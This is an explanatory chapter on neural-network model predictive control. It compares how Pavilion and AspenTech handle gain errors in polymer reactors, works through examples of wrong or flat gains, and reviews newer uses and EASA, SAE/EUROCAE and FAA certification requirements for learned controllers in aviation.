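By 1999, model predictive control had more than 2,000 applications in the process industries. Most used linear models, as Piche, Keeler and colleagues at Pavilion explained that year in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*. A linear model works well if the plant stays near one operating point. A polymer reactor moves between operating points as it switches between grades of plastic, and its response to an input can change by a factor of ten or more during a switch.

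Plants store years of data covering every product grade. But a controller was usually running when the data were recorded, so engineers often cannot infer the plant's dynamics from them, just as one could not infer the motor's strength from pendulum recordings made under a single control law. Engineers can learn the dynamics by stepping an input and watching the response, but such tests are impractical at more than one operating point.

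Pavilion combined historical data with data from step tests. A neural network trained on the historical data predicted the value at which each output settles for given inputs. A linear equation, normally fitted to the step tests, described how the output moves to that value over time. The software rescaled the linear equation so that its gain, the change in the settled output per unit change in an input, matched the slope of the network.

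During a grade change, the gain might fall from 10 to 1. A controller that used only the starting value would overestimate the plant's response for the rest of the transition. Pavilion's software calculated the gain at the start and end and interpolated linearly between them. Engineers could also put limits on both gains. Piche and colleagues say that this helped win over engineers used to linear models and can guarantee how the model extrapolates.

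The method ran in more than 50 applications, including paper-pulp digesters, milk dryers and a refinery's catalytic cracker. The paper gives results for one of them, a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas that had seven inputs and five outputs and produced an average of 230,000 tons a year. The engineers skipped the step tests and relied on historical data and their knowledge of the process. The variance of the main quality measure halved, grade changes took half as long, and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. The controller had been running for two years.

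Halving the variance reduces the typical deviation by 29%. Even if there were no unscheduled shutdowns in the two years, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 a year at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. The paper does not give the earlier rate. It also reports no trial of a linear predictive controller on the same reactor, only that linear and gain-scheduled controllers had limited success on similar reactors. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from predictive control rather than the neural network.

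### Good predictions with the wrong gain

Training usually minimises the error in the predicted output, but a controller also needs the right gain. Suppose the output changes by g for each unit of input, and the model's gain is ĝ. If the output is off target by e, a controller that tries to correct the whole error at once changes the input by e/ĝ. The output then changes by (g/ĝ)e, which leaves an error of

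e⁺ = (1 − g/ĝ)e.

The error shrinks only if g/ĝ is between 0 and 2. A modelled gain that is too large only slows the controller. If the modelled gain is less than half the true gain, the output swings back and forth by growing amounts. If it has the wrong sign, every correction pushes the output further away, as it did for the pendulum. If the controller corrects only a tenth of the error at each step, the ratio can be up to 20, but the sign must still be correct.

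A network can fit the data almost perfectly and still get the gain wrong. Suppose the plant obeys y = u and makes two products, one with u close to 1 and the other with u close to 3. The network

ŷ = 2 + tanh(5(u − 2))

outputs 1.0001 at u = 1 and 2.9999 at u = 3. But tanh is almost flat at both points, so the network's gain there is 0.0009, and the plant's is 1. To raise the output from 1 to 1.1, a controller that relied on this gain would try to increase the input by 110. A controller that used the full curve would choose u = 1.71, and the output would rise to 1.71.

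A model fitted to plant recordings can also get the sign of the gain wrong. Suppose y = u + d, where d is an unrecorded disturbance, and the operators always cancel half of it by setting u = −d/2. Then y = d/2 = −u, so a model with a gain of −1 fits the recordings exactly, although the plant's gain is +1.

A linear model fitted to the same recordings would make the same mistake, so the mistake comes from the data rather than the network. But an engineer checking a linear model has only one gain to check for each pair of input and output, while a network's gain can have the right sign at one operating point and the wrong sign at another.

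### AspenTech's objections and its alternative

*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (Turner and Guiver of AspenTech, 2003) gives ten reasons why neural networks should never control a manufacturing plant. The main ones are the gain errors described above. Flat regions in the network lead to huge control moves, and a gain of the wrong sign closes a valve that should open. The paper adds that networks need frequent retraining because they extrapolate badly and predictive controllers regularly plan through conditions with little data. Some of the other reasons are mainly rhetorical, such as a comparison with a valve designed to stick at random.

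One of the objections applies only to plants with several inputs. Suppose each of two inputs has a gain of 1 on its own output and a gain of c on the other. To raise the first output by 1 without affecting the second, the controller has to change the inputs by

1/(1 − c²) and −c/(1 − c²).

With c = 0.5, these changes are 1.3 and −0.7. With c = 0.99, they are about 50 and −50, although every individual gain still looks reasonable. Limits on individual gains therefore don't prevent this problem.

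Turner and Guiver also criticise an algorithm by Hartman, adopted by Piche and colleagues, that limits a network's gains during training. The algorithm checks the gains at only a small sample of the possible inputs, so it cannot guarantee that they stay within the limits at other inputs.

AspenTech's bounded derivative network replaces the tanh function with its integral, log(cosh x). The slope of this function is tanh x, which always lies between −1 and 1. For example,

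y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x

has a slope between 0.1 and 2.1 everywhere, and far from the data it becomes almost a straight line. For a complete network, the software calculates limits on each gain from the weights and enforces them during training. The calculated limits can be wider than the range the gain actually covers, but they hold for every input.

This guarantee applies to the model and does not make its gain correct. In the example with the operators, a linear fit restricted to gains of at least 0.1 would choose exactly 0.1, a tenth of the plant's gain. A controller that used this model to try to correct the whole error at once would multiply the error by −9 at each step. Turner and Guiver also say that their network is always invertible. This holds for one input and one output if the slope never reaches zero, but with several inputs it requires limits narrow enough to rule out cases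 like c = 0.99.

AspenTech's design is not a universal approximator once the limits on its gains are in force. If heating a reactor raises the yield up to a certain temperature and then lowers it, a network restricted to positive gains cannot represent the decline. The design has been described as a universal approximator, but AspenTech's own patent document, *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator* (2002), says that it is not one.

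AspenTech's evidence from operating plants is no stronger than Pavilion's. Turner and Guiver count more than 30 applications in polymer production and name one, a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany. The grade changes they plot for this plant are simulated. A manager at SABIC Europe, which ran the plant, reports faster transitions and less off-specification material but gives no figures.

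Both companies had a commercial interest in their conclusions. Pavilion's Chevron results come from a conference paper by three people, two of whom also wrote the 1999 paper. AspenTech was selling its alternative and had applied for a patent on it. Neither paper documents a plant failure caused by a wrong gain. The two companies' practices were also more alike than Turner and Guiver's title suggests with its reference to "superceding" neural networks. Both restricted the gains, but they disagreed about whether checks at sampled points were enough.

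### Newer uses in tools, power grids and aircraft

More recent projects differ widely in how much control they give the learned part. At one extreme, *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich and the toolmaker Hilti, describes a network that sets the wrench's motor torque directly, 1,000 times a second. The hammer strikes about every 27 milliseconds, and the tool's small processor is too slow for ordinary predictive control. The researchers therefore corrected a physical model with a Gaussian process, computed the best torques in advance and trained the network to imitate them.

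The network stayed within 2% of the predictive controller throughout 98% of more than 35,000 test trajectories. This measures how well the network imitates the controller, not how well the model describes the wrench. The model leaves out the impacts because the hammer's rebound varies unpredictably. On a custom hardware test bench, the network also tracked its targets better than a simple feedback controller, but there is no record yet from building sites.

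In power systems, a learned model can be useful without controlling anything. Qu, Tao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese manufacturer Midea present such a model in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters*. These inverters connect sources such as batteries to the grid and help keep its voltage and frequency steady. It takes thousands of inverters to match one large generator, but detailed simulations can handle only a few dozen. Manufacturers rarely disclose their control methods, so grid engineers usually cannot write down the equations themselves.

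The Midea model is a neural ODE that also responds to how fast its inputs change. It was trained on simulated data to stand in for inverters in grid studies. It reproduced the decaying oscillations that follow a disturbance, but Qu and colleagues found it hard to match the rate of decay precisely, and a grid study may depend on that rate.

Their training method could also distort the decay rate. It penalises the model if any eigenvalue of I + ΔtJ has a magnitude greater than 1, where J is the model's Jacobian and Δt is the simulation step. With a step of one millisecond, this discourages any 10 Hz oscillation that decays more slowly than about e^(−2t), even if the real inverter's oscillation decays that slowly.

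Most proposed uses of AI in aviation leave control of the aircraft to people or conventional software. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists current examples, including cameras that detect other aircraft or runways, maintenance support, and tools for managing traffic flow. The list includes no flight-control laws. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes a system that helps crews compare options during a flight. Its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions.

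### Traceable requirements and a defined domain

A regulator must approve an aircraft system before it enters service, so the developer needs evidence other than an operating record. For conventional software, reviewers expect every line of code to trace back to a requirement. For the pendulum law T = −0.75θ − 0.5ω, an engineer chooses pole positions that meet a requirement on how quickly the rod must recover, calculates the two gains from them, and uses those gains in the line of code that computes the torque. A reviewer can follow these steps in either direction.

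SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), say that the detailed design produced by training, which in a neural network includes the weights, is not directly traceable to functional needs. The draft instead sets requirements for the network's performance, its data and the development process. EASA calls its version of this approach learning assurance. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), learning assurance aims to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

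Developers must also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned part has to work. Werner and colleagues say that this definition must specify the distributions of the operating parameters as well as their ranges. In the plant with two products, for example, the range looks covered because the data span inputs from 1 to 3, but there are no data in the middle.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of this domain, with no critical gaps. Sampling on a fine grid is impractical for a rigid body with 12 state variables, since even the coarse grid described earlier needed about 7 × 10¹⁵ points. The developer of a controller must also show that the closed loop stays inside the domain and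 specify what happens if it leaves.

### Protection that does not rely on the network

Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level according to the worst effect of its failure. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level C is for those whose failure could have major but less serious effects. The SAE and EUROCAE draft covers networks only up to level C. It also requires training to be complete before deployment, which excludes networks that keep learning in flight.

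A designer who wants to use a network in a more critical function can add independent protection. Established aircraft practice allows a lower assurance level for one part if a second, independent part keeps the first part's failure from becoming catastrophic. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system and can hand control to a trusted backup. Like the safety filters described earlier, the monitor needs a margin for model mismatch.

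In the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, engineers can check the neural network thoroughly. The system looks up its advice to pilots in tables that are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the tables, but it introduces errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net, which saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct. This guarantee is possible because the original tables are finite and known, so software can compare the network with every entry. Engineers can't check a model learned from measurements of a plant this way, because they have no complete table of correct answers to compare it with.

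A human supervisor is not automatically an independent safeguard. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Applicants have to show that the person's role is also realistic in abnormal conditions.

EASA applies a similar principle to software tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on that output without such a check. An engineer who used a neural ODE only to suggest controller gains, and then verified the resulting controller by other means, would therefore have much less to prove about the neural ODE.

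### Aviation rules in late 2026

The European rules for AI in aviation and the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard are still unfinished. EASA published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025 and plans a second to apply the first to individual areas of aviation. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish their standard in June 2026. The target date on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026.

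| Document | Latest known status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September | AI that assists people or cooperates with them |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Supervised learning before deployment, up to level C |

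A neural ODE trained on recordings and then frozen appears to fit the joint standard's definition of supervised learning, but the quadrotor controllers in the previous section do not, because they learned by trial and error. SAE and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a later edition, and a EUROCAE report on the gaps is due in June 2027. EASA's concept paper includes reinforcement learning, but EASA (2026) describes the paper as technical guidance that supports further development of its framework.

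The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. In *AI Work Progress in Air Safety* (2024), the agency says it wants to use existing regulations as far as possible and proceed in small steps. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development.

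### What a classical controller has to show

These rules also apply to linear control laws. The developer has to assess the hazards, assign an assurance level, trace the requirements to code and test the result. Separate standards cover the system, its software and its hardware. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the safety impact determines how much assurance an AI system needs, "as with classical systems".

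For the pendulum, a stability proof would be only part of the evidence. The developer would also have to show that the motor can supply the required torque, that the total delay stays well below 0.32 seconds, and that the system responds safely if the angle sensor fails. A neural controller would need the same evidence, plus evidence about its data and training.

Traceability has limits for classical controllers too. Even if the pendulum's code implements every requirement correctly, the rod will fall if the real motor has less than a third of its modelled strength. Tracing the code would not reveal this error, so the engineer has to compare the model with the physical motor, as with a learned model.

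### Why failures are hard to trace

The vendors' totals of 50 and 30 applications do not include how long the controllers ran or how many the plants later switched off. Choosing which result to publish can also mislead readers. If the results at 50 sites differed only by chance, the best would on average be 2.2 standard deviations better than the mean. There is no evidence that Pavilion chose the Chevron reactor for its good results, but the paper gives no results for the other sites.

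Failures are even harder to count. A reactor can shut down because of a stuck valve, a faulty sensor, contaminated raw material or a wrong gain in the controller's model, and the production log may look much the same in each case. To trace a shutdown to the model, an investigator would need the gain the model calculated at the time and enough data to estimate the true one. Many plants also have a separate shutdown system that stops the process before anything breaks. In those plants, a wrong gain reduces production but does not cause an accident that outsiders would investigate.

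Less serious errors may not look like failures. A controller whose modelled gain is three times too large is still stable, but it corrects only a third of the error at each step. Operators might think the plant is just slow to respond.

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. If operators stored the model's predicted response to each control move alongside the measured one, they could estimate the gain error directly. Outside researchers could use those records to count failures caused by the model, but only if the operators published them.
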